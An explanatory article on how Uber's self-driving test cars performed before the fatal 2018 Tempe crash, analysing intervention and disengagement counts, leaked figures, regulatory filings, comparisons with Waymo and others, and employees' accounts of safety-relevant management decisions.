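# How well Uber's self-driving cars drove before the 2018 Tempe crash: intervention rates and other performance figures

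## Uber's test programme and how interventions are counted

The ride-hailing company Uber founded its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in Pittsburgh in 2015 to build and test self-driving cars, which began carrying passengers there in September 2016. That December, ATG put cars on the streets of San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. Uber argued that a car with a person supervising it did not count as autonomous under state law. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations a week later. Uber sent them to Arizona, which required no permit and whose governor publicly welcomed them. By early 2018 ATG was testing in Pittsburgh, San Francisco, Toronto and the Arizona cities of Tempe and Scottsdale, according to the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between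 Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the night of 18 March 2018, one of ATG's cars, a modified Volvo XC90 in autonomous mode with an employee at the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. ATG stopped all its public-road testing the next day.

Outsiders have judged Uber's cars largely by the average number of miles they drove between interventions, Uber's term for moments when a human took control. California's regulators used a similar but not identical measure, called disengagements. A car that drives better should need less help, but whether either count reflects a car's skill depends on what the person in the driver's seat is trying to do and which takeovers are counted.

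### The safety driver's job

Every test car had an employee in the driver's seat, whom ATG called a vehicle operator, though "safety driver" is the more common term. The software could take control only on routes that ATG had already mapped in detail by driving them manually with the sensors recording. On those routes it did all the driving, including lane changes, turns and stops at traffic lights. Around Tempe, ATG limited it to 45 mph and kept it off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but let it run by day or night.

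The safety driver had to watch both the road and the software, with hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. ATG allowed drivers to do this for up to ten hours between rest periods, with breaks. New drivers trained for at least three weeks, partly on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background document to the crash report, the driver had to take over if the car ran a red light, strayed into another lane, left its intended route or made any other unsafe manoeuvre.

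ATG had a narrower rule for emergencies. The NTSB found that ATG relied on the driver as its main safeguard when a collision threatened, but expected a takeover only if a crash was imminent, not if the software had merely misread an object. These instructions conflict, and a driver who takes over at every doubtful manoeuvre will intervene much more often than one who waits until a crash is imminent, even with the same software on the same road.

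### How autonomous mode ends

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes two ways autonomous mode could end. The driver could end it immediately by braking, steering, accelerating, pushing down a red knob on the centre console or unbuckling the seat belt. The system could also return control to the driver.

Some handbacks to the driver were sudden. When a sensor failed, or even when data recording had a fault, the driver heard an alert at the same moment the system disengaged. Other handbacks were predictable, such as when the car was about to leave the mapped area, and the driver got an alert in advance. If the driver didn't take the wheel, another alert sounded and the car gradually slowed down.

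A raw count of exits from autonomous mode gives equal weight to an ordinary disengagement and a takeover at the moment of a crash. Both occurred on the fatal trip. 19 minutes and 25 seconds before the crash, the car's tablet recorded an alert that the system was disengaging. The driver took the wheel three seconds later, tagged the event, and switched autonomous mode back on ten seconds after that. The driver's next takeover came 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

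### How a takeover reached the record

ATG mounted the tablet on the centre of the dashboard, over Volvo's own screen. When a driver took over, two icons appeared on it for ten seconds. "Critical" was for takeovers in potentially hazardous situations, and "Autonomy" was for takeovers in nonhazardous ones, usually because the software had done something odd. ATG told drivers to press one of the icons if possible, and to report the takeover to a supervisor after pulling over or finishing the route. Drivers could also use the tablet to tag an outside event of interest (such as a stopped school bus), a strange action by the software, or trouble with the equipment in the car. Each tag took at most two taps while the car was moving.

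The operator who had just grabbed the wheel made the first classification of a takeover as serious or harmless, and had ten seconds to do so while driving. Some takeovers presumably went unclassified. Until autumn 2017, a second employee in the passenger seat did the tagging on a laptop, so tags from before and after that change may not be directly comparable.

A driver who presses the "Critical" icon is guessing what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. It might have braked a moment later. Engineers can test such guesses by replaying the recorded sensor data in a simulation, but then the count depends on the simulation as well as on the driver.

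### Three averages and an invented example

Uber tracked three averages, each the miles driven in autonomous mode divided by the number of events of a particular kind.

Miles per intervention (MPI) is the number of miles driven divided by the number of interventions Uber counted, which excluded some kinds of takeover. Miles per critical intervention counts only takeovers that drivers made to prevent likely harm or damage. This standard is stricter than the one for the tablet's "Critical" icon, which drivers could press for a potentially hazardous situation, so a press did not necessarily count as a critical intervention in the company's figures.

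Uber used "bad experience" to mean hard braking, a jerk or any other behaviour that might startle a passenger. These events count towards miles per bad experience whether or not the driver takes over. Hard braking for a plastic bag would count even if the car then drove on by itself, but a driver calmly taking the wheel ahead of roadworks would not.

To see the effect of the counting rule, suppose a car drives 100 miles in autonomous mode. The system hands back control 20 times for routine reasons, such as reaching the end of the mapped area. The driver takes over 7 times out of caution and once to avoid hitting someone.

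| What the count includes (invented example) | Events | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Every exit from autonomous mode | 28 | 3.6 |
| Takeovers by the driver, cautious or critical | 8 | 12.5 |
| Critical takeovers only | 1 | 100 |

All three figures are correct and describe the same car on the same day, yet the highest is 28 times the lowest. If one company reports 12.5 miles per intervention and another reports 3.6, readers can't tell which company's cars drive better unless they know what each company counted.

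The figure of 100 is also very uncertain because it rests on a single event. One more critical takeover would have halved it. If such events happen independently and at a steady rate, one in 100 miles is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true average of anywhere from about 18 to nearly 4,000 miles between them. Routine takeovers are common enough to count reliably, but they have little to do with danger. A test fleet has to drive a very long way to get a stable average for critical takeovers, which are much more closely related to danger.

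### What else moves the number

Even with a fixed counting rule, the average can change while the software stays exactly as it was.

Instructions to drivers can raise the average even if the car drives no better. If managers in the invented example asked for fewer precautionary takeovers, and the 7 fell to 3, the middle figure would double from 12.5 miles to 25. An inattentive driver has the same effect, because each necessary takeover the driver misses makes the average higher than it should be.

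The route matters at least as much. The NTSB found that ATG's main test route in Tempe was an 11.2-mile loop, which its cars had travelled about 50,000 times by the time of the crash. If each run covered the whole loop, that comes to about 560,000 miles. These repeated miles help show whether a new version of the software handles a familiar road better than the last one, but they are much weaker evidence about roads the car has not driven. A route that repeatedly crosses the edge of the mapped area also produces many handbacks that a loop inside the area avoids.

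A car on a quiet 45 mph road should drive more miles per intervention than one on a busy city street, because it covers those miles quickly and meets few people. At the NTSB's request, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours along about 500 feet of Mill Avenue, next to the crash site. The count was probably higher than usual because a nearby business was holding a musical event. A busy street in a city centre can have as many people in a few minutes.

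An average over several months mixes all of this with different versions of the software, which ATG was updating continually. Drivers had a briefing on the latest tests or upgrades at every shift. A rising figure could reflect better software, easier roads or new instructions to drivers, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

### What California and Arizona asked for

California required companies with a testing permit to keep data on every disengagement, under a section of the California Code of Regulations titled *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. The section's 2024 text defines a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation requires the test driver to take immediate manual control. The California DMV (2019) described disengagements in much the same terms the year after the crash.

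The definition leaves room for judgement. In the invented example, the critical takeover clearly counts. The 7 cautious ones count if safety required them, which is for the company to decide. A handback caused by a broken sensor is a failure of the technology, but on a natural reading a handback at the edge of the map is not. If all 20 handbacks happened at the edge of the map, the company could defend any total from 1 to 8. The DMV has since described the rule more broadly. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for new regulations in 2026, it wrote that the old rule had covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which would make the total 28.

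Permit holders had to file a report by 1 January each year covering the twelve months to the end of November, and the DMV published the results. Each report gave the number of disengagements, their circumstances and location, and the miles driven in autonomous mode on public roads. But a company's first report covered the period from when its permit was issued to 30 November of the following year. Uber received its California permit in March 2017, so its first report was not due until January 2019, more than nine months after Herzberg's death.

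In 2019 the DMV cautioned that the reports were "not intended to compare one company with another" or to support broad conclusions about what the technology could do. People compared the companies anyway, since there was little else to compare. In February 2026 the California DMV (2026) released a set of reports covering more than 9 million miles. That spring it dropped disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced replacement rules that call for data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, the last of which Uber had counted among its bad experiences.

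Arizona did not require companies to report how often safety drivers had to take the wheel. The governor's executive order of August 2015, in force when ATG arrived, allowed self-driving cars on public roads with or without a person inside. The NTSB found that the order's only requirement for how they operated was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, should be able to direct the vehicle if necessary. The order did not tell the state's transportation department to ask for applications or performance data. A second order, on 1 March 2018, asked companies testing without anyone in the car to declare in writing that they met certain conditions. ATG did not have to submit this declaration because it had a driver in every car. At the time of the crash, it kept 40 test cars in Tempe and employed 254 safety drivers there.

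## Leaked company figures and the California filing

Arizona required no reports and none were due yet in California, so the first public figures on Uber's driving came from leaks. In March 2017 Recode, a technology news site, and BuzzFeed News each obtained internal performance reports. The New York Times obtained later documents and wrote about them in the week of the crash. Uber's official count for California came out in February 2019, eleven months after the company stopped testing.

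### The leaks of March 2017

Recode's documents covered Uber's whole fleet. *Uber's self-driving car tests aren't going as well as planned* (Engadget, 2017) reports that 43 cars drove 20,354 miles in autonomous mode in the week ending 8 March 2017. They averaged 0.8 miles per intervention and 196 miles per critical intervention. *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) rounds the second figure to 200. These averages imply about 25,000 interventions that week, of which about 100 were critical.

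MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, gave the fullest account of how the figures had changed since January. Miles per intervention rose from 0.9 in January to 1.0 in February, then fell to 0.71 before reaching 0.8. Miles per bad experience fell from 4.5 in mid-January to 2 by February and were still at 2 in early March. Miles per critical intervention varied much more, falling from 125 at the start of February to 50 a week later, then rising to 160, dropping to 115 and finally reaching 196.

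Swings that large are unlikely to be due to chance. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* says the fleet was driving 18,000 miles a week in early February. At that mileage, the drop from 125 to 50 miles between critical interventions means that these interventions rose from about 144 one week to 360 the next. Morris gives only 5,000 miles a week for early February, but a rise from 40 to 100 would still be far more than random variation normally produces. New software, new routes or a change in how Uber classified takeovers could each have caused the increase.

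The most widely repeated figure, about 200 miles per critical intervention, was the best of the five weeks. If the fleet drove roughly the same distance each week, it averaged about 104 miles over all five.

*Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, by Anand for BuzzFeed News, reported figures for two routes in Arizona in the week of 5 March. On Scottsdale Road, a straight, multi-lane street 24 miles long, the cars averaged 0.67 miles per intervention and 2 miles per bad experience. Uber's report described the passenger experience there as "not great", though better than the week before, when there had been one "harmful" incident, meaning one that might have injured someone.

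On a loop at Arizona State University the cars did better, averaging 1.3 miles per intervention and 7 miles per bad experience, improvements of 15 and 22 per cent on the previous week. They drove 449 miles there that week without a critical intervention, but this could have been chance, since a car that averaged 196 miles per critical intervention would drive that far without one about one time in ten.

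The cars averaged almost twice as many miles per intervention on one route as on the other, in the same state and week. Anand converted the Scottsdale Road result to 1.49 interventions per mile. Inverse then mixed up the figures and reported that humans took over "once every 1.49 miles" overall, which is farther than the cars averaged on either route.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who advised the US transport department on automation, told Anand that one week of data was too little to judge Uber's progress. Smith thought the figures suggested that drivers often stepped in out of caution, even when no crash was imminent. But Smith said a company would want far better and more consistent results before removing the drivers. Smith also doubted that human drivers gave passengers a bad experience nearly as often as Uber's cars did.

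### What Uber counted in 2017

The two leaks came with different accounts of which disengagements were counted. According to IBTimes UK, the figures that Recode obtained left out accidental disengagements and those at the end of a journey. SiliconANGLE's *Leaked documents show Uber’s self-driving car fleet is prone to accidents* (2017) lists a third category, "early takeovers", but describes all three as things that drivers intervened to prevent. That makes little sense, and early takeovers were more likely excluded too. Uber, however, told BuzzFeed News that its disengagements could include both times when the system handed back control and the car's return of control towards the end of a trip.

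This difference could matter a lot on short trips. The university loop figures work out to about 345 interventions in 449 miles, and the cars made 128 passenger trips that week. If each trip ended with a handback that Uber counted, and those trips made up all the miles, then leaving out the handbacks would raise the average from 1.3 miles between interventions to about 2.1, and the cars would still have needed frequent help.

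IBTimes UK gives the threshold for a critical intervention as harm to someone or more than $5,000 of damage. Anand describes critical interventions as cases where the driver took over to prevent a likely collision or the system handed control back.

Uber declined to discuss the leaked figures with BuzzFeed News. It told Inverse that takeover rates were inconsistent between companies because the companies recorded different kinds of takeover. That was a fair point, and it also applied to Uber's own figures.

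### The thirteen-mile target

On 23 March 2018, five days after the crash, the New York Times published a report based on about 100 pages of internal documents and interviews with people familiar with Uber's testing. The Times's main finding, also reported by the Phoenix television station 12 News, was that Uber's cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. The cars had trouble in construction zones and beside tall vehicles. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* also reported that the cars were not meeting the target as of March.

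Other outlets misreported the target as the cars' actual performance. Boing Boing (2018) wrote that Uber's cars needed a human every 13 miles on average, and Cheddar wrote that they could go "just 13 miles" before needing one. Both outlets meant to show how badly Uber was doing, but their mistake made its cars look better than the Times had. The real average was below 13 miles, and these accounts don't show how far below.

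Even so, the target was ambitious compared with the previous year's figures. If Uber was still counting the same way, its Arizona cars would have had to improve tenfold on the 1.3 miles recorded on the university loop, or nearly twentyfold on the 0.67 miles recorded on Scottsdale Road.

According to Inverse, Uber spokesman Matt Kallman told the Times that "safety is our primary concern every step of the way" and that the company was heartbroken and helping investigators. Uber's public reply did not address the figure.

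### Uber's California filing

Uber had filed nothing in California by then because its permit was too new. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that followed the filings, noted that only companies with permits from before 1 January 2017 had to report on 2017. Uber got its permit in March 2017, so its first report covered the period up to 30 November 2018.

The California DMV published that report with 47 others in February 2019. According to Consumer Watchdog, Uber had recorded 70,165 disengagements in 26,899 miles, or one every 0.38 miles. *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (Crowe, 2019) ranked 28 companies by miles per disengagement and put Uber last. Techwire gave Uber's average as 0.35 miles per disengagement, which does not match these totals.

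Techwire and Crowe described the reports as covering the year from the end of November 2017, but under the rule for first reports, Uber's period would start eight months earlier. Either way, all the miles should predate the crash. *Uber gives up autonomous vehicle testing rights in California*, an Associated Press story in TribLIVE, reported that Uber suspended testing in the state immediately after the crash and let its permit expire on 31 March 2018.

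Uber's California operation was small. Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Autonomous Car Testing in California* (2018) reports that it had about 20 cars over the previous year. At its March 2017 pace, Uber's whole self-driving fleet would have covered all the miles in the filing in about nine days.

How Uber counted disengagements matters more than the size of its fleet. Techwire reported that Uber said many of the disengagements were precautionary. At an average of 15 mph, a disengagement every 0.38 miles is about one every 90 seconds. Drivers could hardly have faced real danger that often, so the total probably includes many routine exits from autonomous mode.

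For *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) converted the filings into spreadsheets that list each company's monthly miles and its manual and automatic disengagements. Uber had so many individual records that the team had to split them into two files.

Uber's total also distorts any statistic that pools the companies. *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) counted 159,870 disengagements in 3.7 million miles of California driving from 2014 to 2018. Uber accounted for 44 per cent of the disengagements but, by the mileage in its filing, less than 1 per cent of the miles. Apple accounted for another 48 per cent of the disengagements. It is much more likely that these two companies counted disengagements differently from the rest than that their cars had nearly all the problems.

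Uber's 13-mile target in Arizona was about 34 times its California result. The Arizona cars may not have met the target, but even half of it would be 17 times the California result. Uber was testing the same model of car in both states. California's figure may include older software, and San Francisco is harder to drive in than suburban Arizona. A difference in counting probably also explains much of the gap, since roads and software alone are unlikely to produce one this wide.

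### The comparison with Waymo

Most reports on Uber's figures compare them with those of Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In the year to November 2017, Waymo's cars drove 352,545 miles in California with 63 disengagements, or one every 5,596 miles, according to Insurance Journal's *Fewest Human Interventions for Waymo’s Autonomous Car Tests in California* (2018). An earlier comparison, IBTimes UK's *Alphabet's Waymo '5,000 times better' than Uber at autonomous driving, statistics show* (2017), divided Waymo's 2016 result by Uber's leaked figure of about one mile. It attributed both numbers to California's DMV, though Uber had not yet filed anything with the DMV.

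| Company and place | Period | Events counted | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, whole fleet | Week ending 8 March 2017 | Interventions | 0.8 |
| Uber, whole fleet | Week ending 8 March 2017 | Critical interventions | 196 |
| Uber, Scottsdale Road | Week of 5 March 2017 | Interventions | 0.67 |
| Uber, university loop | Week of 5 March 2017 | Interventions | 1.3 |
| Waymo, California | December 2016 to November 2017 | Reported disengagements | 5,596 |
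| Cruise, California | December 2016 to November 2017 | Reported disengagements | 1,254 |
| Uber, Arizona | March 2018 | Interventions | Below the target of 13 |
| Uber, California | Up to March 2018 | Reported disengagements | 0.38 |

Taken at face value, Waymo's cars went about 14,600 times as far between disengagements as Uber's did in California. Apple's filing shows how much the method of counting can contribute to a gap like that. Until June 2018, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), Apple reported every manual takeover and every software disengagement. It had 76,557 in 24,604 miles, or one every 0.32 miles, which is slightly worse than Uber. From July it reported only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a crash or a traffic violation. There were 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles.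 Apple's average distance between disengagements rose more than 6,000-fold, far more than its cars could have improved over one summer.

In its 2016 report, Waymo wrote that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, and that these disengagements "number in the many thousands" each year. It considered the vast majority routine and reported only 124, in 635,868 miles. The DMV allowed this, because it had worded its definition to keep companies from reporting every routine disengagement. Waymo presumably counted the same way the next year, when its rate barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.18 per thousand miles (Waymo, 2018).

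By a rough calculation, a fuller count would remove most of Waymo's 14,600-fold lead over Uber but still leave a large one. If "many thousands" meant 10,000, all of them in California, Waymo's average for 2016 would fall from 5,128 miles to about 63, which is about 160 times Uber's 0.38. If it meant 100,000, which stretches the phrase, the average would be about 6 miles, or about 17 times Uber's.

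Uber's critical interventions can also be compared with Waymo's California figure, since they exclude most of Uber's routine takeovers. Waymo's 5,596 miles per disengagement is about 29 times Uber's miles per critical intervention in its best reported week, and about 54 times its rough average over the five weeks. California's rule covers any takeover that safe operation requires, whereas Uber's critical category covered only likely harm or costly damage, so Uber would have had more events to report under California's rule and the gap would have been wider.

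Waymo's reported figure also included some unnecessary takeovers. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, explained in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable. Waymo then checks each case in simulation. Templeton expected Waymo's cars to go much further between necessary takeovers than between reported ones. By then, the average distance between reported takeovers had reached 11,017 miles, according to Waymo (2019).

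Differences in roads and drivers could explain part of the gap. Morris said Uber had driven many of its miles in urban Pittsburgh, which is arguably harder than a California highway. Waymo described its miles as a mix of city streets, neighbourhoods and freeways. Smith told The Verge, as quoted in Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*, that a company wanting to look better could log easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing elsewhere. Waymo's programme was also years older than Uber's, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that disengagements may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if the system hasn't changed.

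Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, did most of its testing in San Francisco, so its record is a partial check on how much the roads affect these figures. Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt said in 2017 that a minute of testing there was worth about an hour in the suburbs, Crowe reported. Vogt had an obvious interest in saying so, but the streets are certainly difficult. Consumer Watchdog reported that Cruise had 105 disengagements in 131,676 miles in the year to November 2017, or one every 1,254 miles. (Insurance Journal gives 1,214, which does not fit those totals.) Cruise's average distance between disengagements was about six times Uber's best figure for critical interventions, so hard city streets alone probably don't explain Uber's result.

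Cruise's record also shows how quickly these numbers could change. Morris gives its 2016 rate as 18.5 disengagements per thousand miles, or one every 54 miles, so its average distance between disengagements rose about 23-fold in a year. Uber's critical-intervention figures date from early 2017, and its cars could have improved a great deal before the crash.

Like the California DMV, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns against using the reports to compare companies, because developers choose their own vehicles, routes and test strategies. This is a good reason to distrust a precise ranking, especially of companies with similar results, but a weaker reason to dismiss a gap that remains after allowing for the most obvious differences in counting.

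In early 2017, Waymo's cars probably drove tens of times as far as Uber's between comparable takeovers, though an unknown part of the difference came from Waymo's easier roads. The leaked figures do not show how much of that gap remained by March 2018, because the only figure from that month is a target, and it covers interventions of all kinds.

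## Employees' accounts of pressure to show progress

ATG's managers set targets for how well the cars should drive, and some employees believed the pressure to meet them made testing more dangerous. Most of these employees spoke anonymously after the crash, but reporters also saw emails and planning documents written before it.

### The driverless goal of 2016

A few weeks after Uber began carrying passengers in Pittsburgh in September 2016, Anthony Levandowski, who then led the self-driving programme, gave engineers a new goal of having cars ready by January 2017 to drive in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel. Anand saw the goal in an internal planning document. Engineers objected that it was too aggressive, and in December Uber launched a much more modest trial in San Francisco, with two employees in each car.

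One of those cars ran a red light on the first day. Uber blamed human error, but the New York Times later reported that the car had been driving itself. In January 2017, when the cars were supposed to be ready to drive alone, they averaged 0.9 miles per intervention.

Uber's later target dates were still ambitious. Eric Meyhofer, who took over from Levandowski in spring 2017, said in January 2018 that Uber planned to carry passengers without backup drivers at about the same time as its competitors, which expected to start by 2019 at the latest (Contant, 2018). *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) says The New York Times found an earlier goal of a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018.

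### Two planned demonstrations

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017 and considered closing the self-driving programme before deciding that it had long-term value, according to a New York Times report cited in Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*. The Times also reported that Khosrowshahi planned to ride in one of the cars in April 2018. ATG's leaders in the Phoenix area wanted the ride to be "glitch-free", in the Times's words, reprinted in Autofile's *Uber had issues prior to crash* (2018).

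In November 2018, Business Insider published an investigation based on internal emails, meeting notes and interviews with seven people who worked at ATG at the time of the crash. Some of them called Khosrowshahi's planned trip "Dara's ride". They alleged that ATG's leaders feared he would cancel the project and eliminate their jobs, which paid directors around $1 million a year.

The leaders were also planning a big public demonstration for the end of the year. In November 2017 Eric Hanson, of ATG's product team, emailed a document that asked engineers to think about measures of rider experience and allowed only one bad experience per ride at that demonstration. Business Insider saw the email. The limit applied to the demonstration, though some later accounts attach it to Khosrowshahi's ride.

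A software developer called the target "an awfully high bar", and figures from earlier that year support this. At the March 2017 average of 2 miles per bad experience on Scottsdale Road, a 10-mile ride would have had about five. If bad experiences occurred at random, only about 4 per cent of such rides would have stayed within the limit. To stay within it on nine rides out of ten, the cars would have needed to average about 19 miles per bad experience, a large improvement even with eight months to make it.

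The NTSB found that ATG stopped carrying passengers that same month to concentrate on development and testing. A smoother ride would therefore mostly benefit guests at demonstrations and ATG's own drivers for the time being.

### How a smoother ride can mean reacting to less

A self-driving car's sensors constantly pick up things that might be obstacles. The software estimates how likely each one is to be real and in the way, and brakes when that likelihood passes some threshold. Employees told Business Insider that ATG's software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving objects. Uber denied this and said the cars stopped for actual branches in the road. A former safety driver told CityLab (2018) that the cars sometimes braked for steam rising from a pothole.

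Engineers can reduce needless braking by making the software better at distinguishing real obstacles from false alarms, but this is slow. Raising the threshold for braking is quicker, but the car will then also fail to brake for some real obstacles.

Suppose a car detects 100 possible obstacles, of which 95 are shadows or steam and 5 are real. If it brakes hard for all of them, it makes 95 needless stops. If engineers raise the threshold so that it brakes for only 20, 4 of them real, the needless stops fall to 16, but the car doesn't brake for one real obstacle. If every hard stop counts as a bad experience, the car's miles per bad experience have risen fivefold, even though it is more likely to hit something.

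Templeton argued in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (2018) that every driver, human or software, makes some compromise of this kind, because a car that braked at every doubt would be unusable. Templeton thought a company could manage with a high threshold if its safety drivers were good. An alert driver would take over before the car reached the fifth obstacle, which would add one intervention to the count.

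### The decision to suppress emergency manoeuvres

Two days after Hanson's document, several ATG engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. According to Business Insider, they wrote that such manoeuvres were risky if the safety driver did not take over in time and other drivers were not attentive, so "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions". A few weeks later, ATG restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not to brake hard.

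ATG gave the NTSB a similar reason, saying it worried about false alarms, in which the car would detect a nonexistent danger and make an extreme manoeuvre. This was a real safety concern, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow can cause a crash behind it.

According to the NTSB, the software in use at the time of the crash restricted emergency braking in some situations rather than "turning off" the feature altogether. If avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking, the car held off braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. At 45 mph, a car travels 66 feet in that time. ATG expected the driver to take over, but the car gave no alert during the delay. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked if braking within the limits could still prevent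 a collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

Volvo's own emergency braking was also off whenever ATG's software was driving, for a separate reason. Volvo and ATG told investigators that the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

Some employees suspected that the demonstrations also influenced the engineers' decision. Business Insider's main evidence is the two-day gap and one employee's remark that gentler reactions might also make the ride smoother. In its investigation, Business Insider wrote only that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part, to please the boss". Matousek and Bort later stated the motive as fact in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, but described no new document.

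Both explanations could be true, because fewer false alarms would make the ride smoother and the cars less likely to cause a crash behind them. The passage that Business Insider quotes from the engineers' email mentions only safety. The timing suggests that Hanson's document may have prompted the change, but the engineers could already have been discussing it before the document went out.

In Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*, former safety driver Ryan Kelley described a day in December 2017 when new software made the car brake hard, unnecessarily, for anyone walking on the pavement. After three hours, Kelley had a pounding head and blurred vision. The manager responsible for safety tried the car, then took drivers off the route until engineers fixed the problem. This happened weeks after the engineers' email, so their change had not ended hard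 braking altogether.

Templeton doubted that "disabled" was the right word, since ATG may never have had emergency braking that worked well enough to use. But Templeton saw little reason not to warn the driver of a probable obstacle. ATG's explanation is weak on this point. Frequent false warnings might have taught drivers to ignore them, but a sound inside the car would not have caused a rear-end crash.

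After the crash, ATG removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was using newer software and driving no faster than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary in 2017.

### Bonuses and mileage

Several of Business Insider's sources said that ATG paid some employees bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. One former engineer blamed the bonuses for "everything that drives bad behaviors". Uber replied that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had recently ended them. Neither Uber nor the sources said what the milestones were, so it is unclear whether any depended on miles per intervention. Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created bad incentives.

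Safety drivers described pressure to cover more miles. Kelley told CityLab that drivers had no formal mileage goals, but that some managers pressed him to drive further and skip breaks. He told Business Insider that in December 2017 managers discouraged even toilet stops, because restarting the system could take up to an hour. Uber said drivers could take breaks of 10 to 15 minutes when needed. Kelley had a grievance against Uber, which had fired him in January 2018 for letting the car roll through a stop sign. He denied that the car had done so, but Uber said he had eventually admitted it.

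Uber's self-driving cars reached two million miles in December 2017, 100 days after their first million, according to The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018). They averaged about 70,000 miles a week over those 100 days, more than three times the pace of March 2017.

ATG's formal rewards for safety drivers do not seem to have depended on mileage. The driver in the Tempe crash had earned one for the last quarter of 2017, and ATG told the NTSB that the criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

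### From two safety drivers to one

In September and October 2017, ATG moved the passenger-seat employee's work to the person at the wheel. ATG told the NTSB that this let it run more test vehicles, and that the new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person. Uber spokeswoman Sarah Abboud gave a similar explanation to WESA, a Pittsburgh radio station, while the cars were still running. Abboud said Uber was building cars every day and wanted to make better use of its drivers "rather than hiring on a ton more". Uber still sent out two people to test new hardware or software configurations.

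Employees who criticised the change gave a similar account of its purpose but disagreed with Uber about what the second person had contributed. Uber told CityLab that the second person had only taken notes and had never been responsible for safety. Kelley and another dismissed driver said the second person also watched the pavements for people about to step out and helped the driver stay alert through long shifts. Some employees had warned managers that a driver working alone might lose concentration, according to Matousek's summary of the Times report.

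The tablet also distracted drivers. One software engineer told Business Insider that using it was like watching a phone "10 to 15% of the time". Abboud said drivers could enter information once they had stopped or were otherwise in a safe position, but the icons for classifying a takeover disappeared after ten seconds. When ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car to do the tagging and help watch the road, which was close to what the critics had wanted.

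Templeton found ATG's reasoning odd because safety drivers are much easier to find than test cars, and a rich company can hire more. Using one driver per car would mainly help in the short term, while new drivers trained, and Templeton suspected that ATG was hurrying because of the coming demonstration. Business Insider reported only that the change let ATG log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers.

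If drivers working alone missed more necessary takeovers, the change would also have raised miles per intervention.

### Robbie Miller's email

Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to Meyhofer, software chief Jon Thomason and five other executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash. *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (Efrati, The Information, December 2018) made the email public.

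Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the safety driver's behaviour or the technology. He added that ATG had damaged a car nearly every other day in February and "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". The BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* describes two of his examples. One car drove along the pavement for several metres, and another avoided a crash only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved. Miller complained that managers did not review the logs of such incidents for days or weeks. According to Gizmodo, he would not have been surprised if the pavement incident had grounded the entire fleet at Waymo, where he had worked.

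His two crash figures are roughly consistent. If a car was damaged every other day in February, there were 14 incidents that month. At one incident per 15,000 miles, the fleet would have driven about 210,000 miles, compared with about 280,000 at its late-2017 pace.

Miller also wrote that drivers took over every one to three miles and that near misses happened as often as every 100 miles, according to The Verge. The leaked averages from a year earlier were about 0.8 miles per intervention and 104 miles per critical intervention. If Miller counted the same things, takeovers had become somewhat rarer but were still far more frequent than the target of one every 13 miles, and dangerous moments were about as common as before. His are the only figures in these accounts for the whole fleet shortly before the crash.

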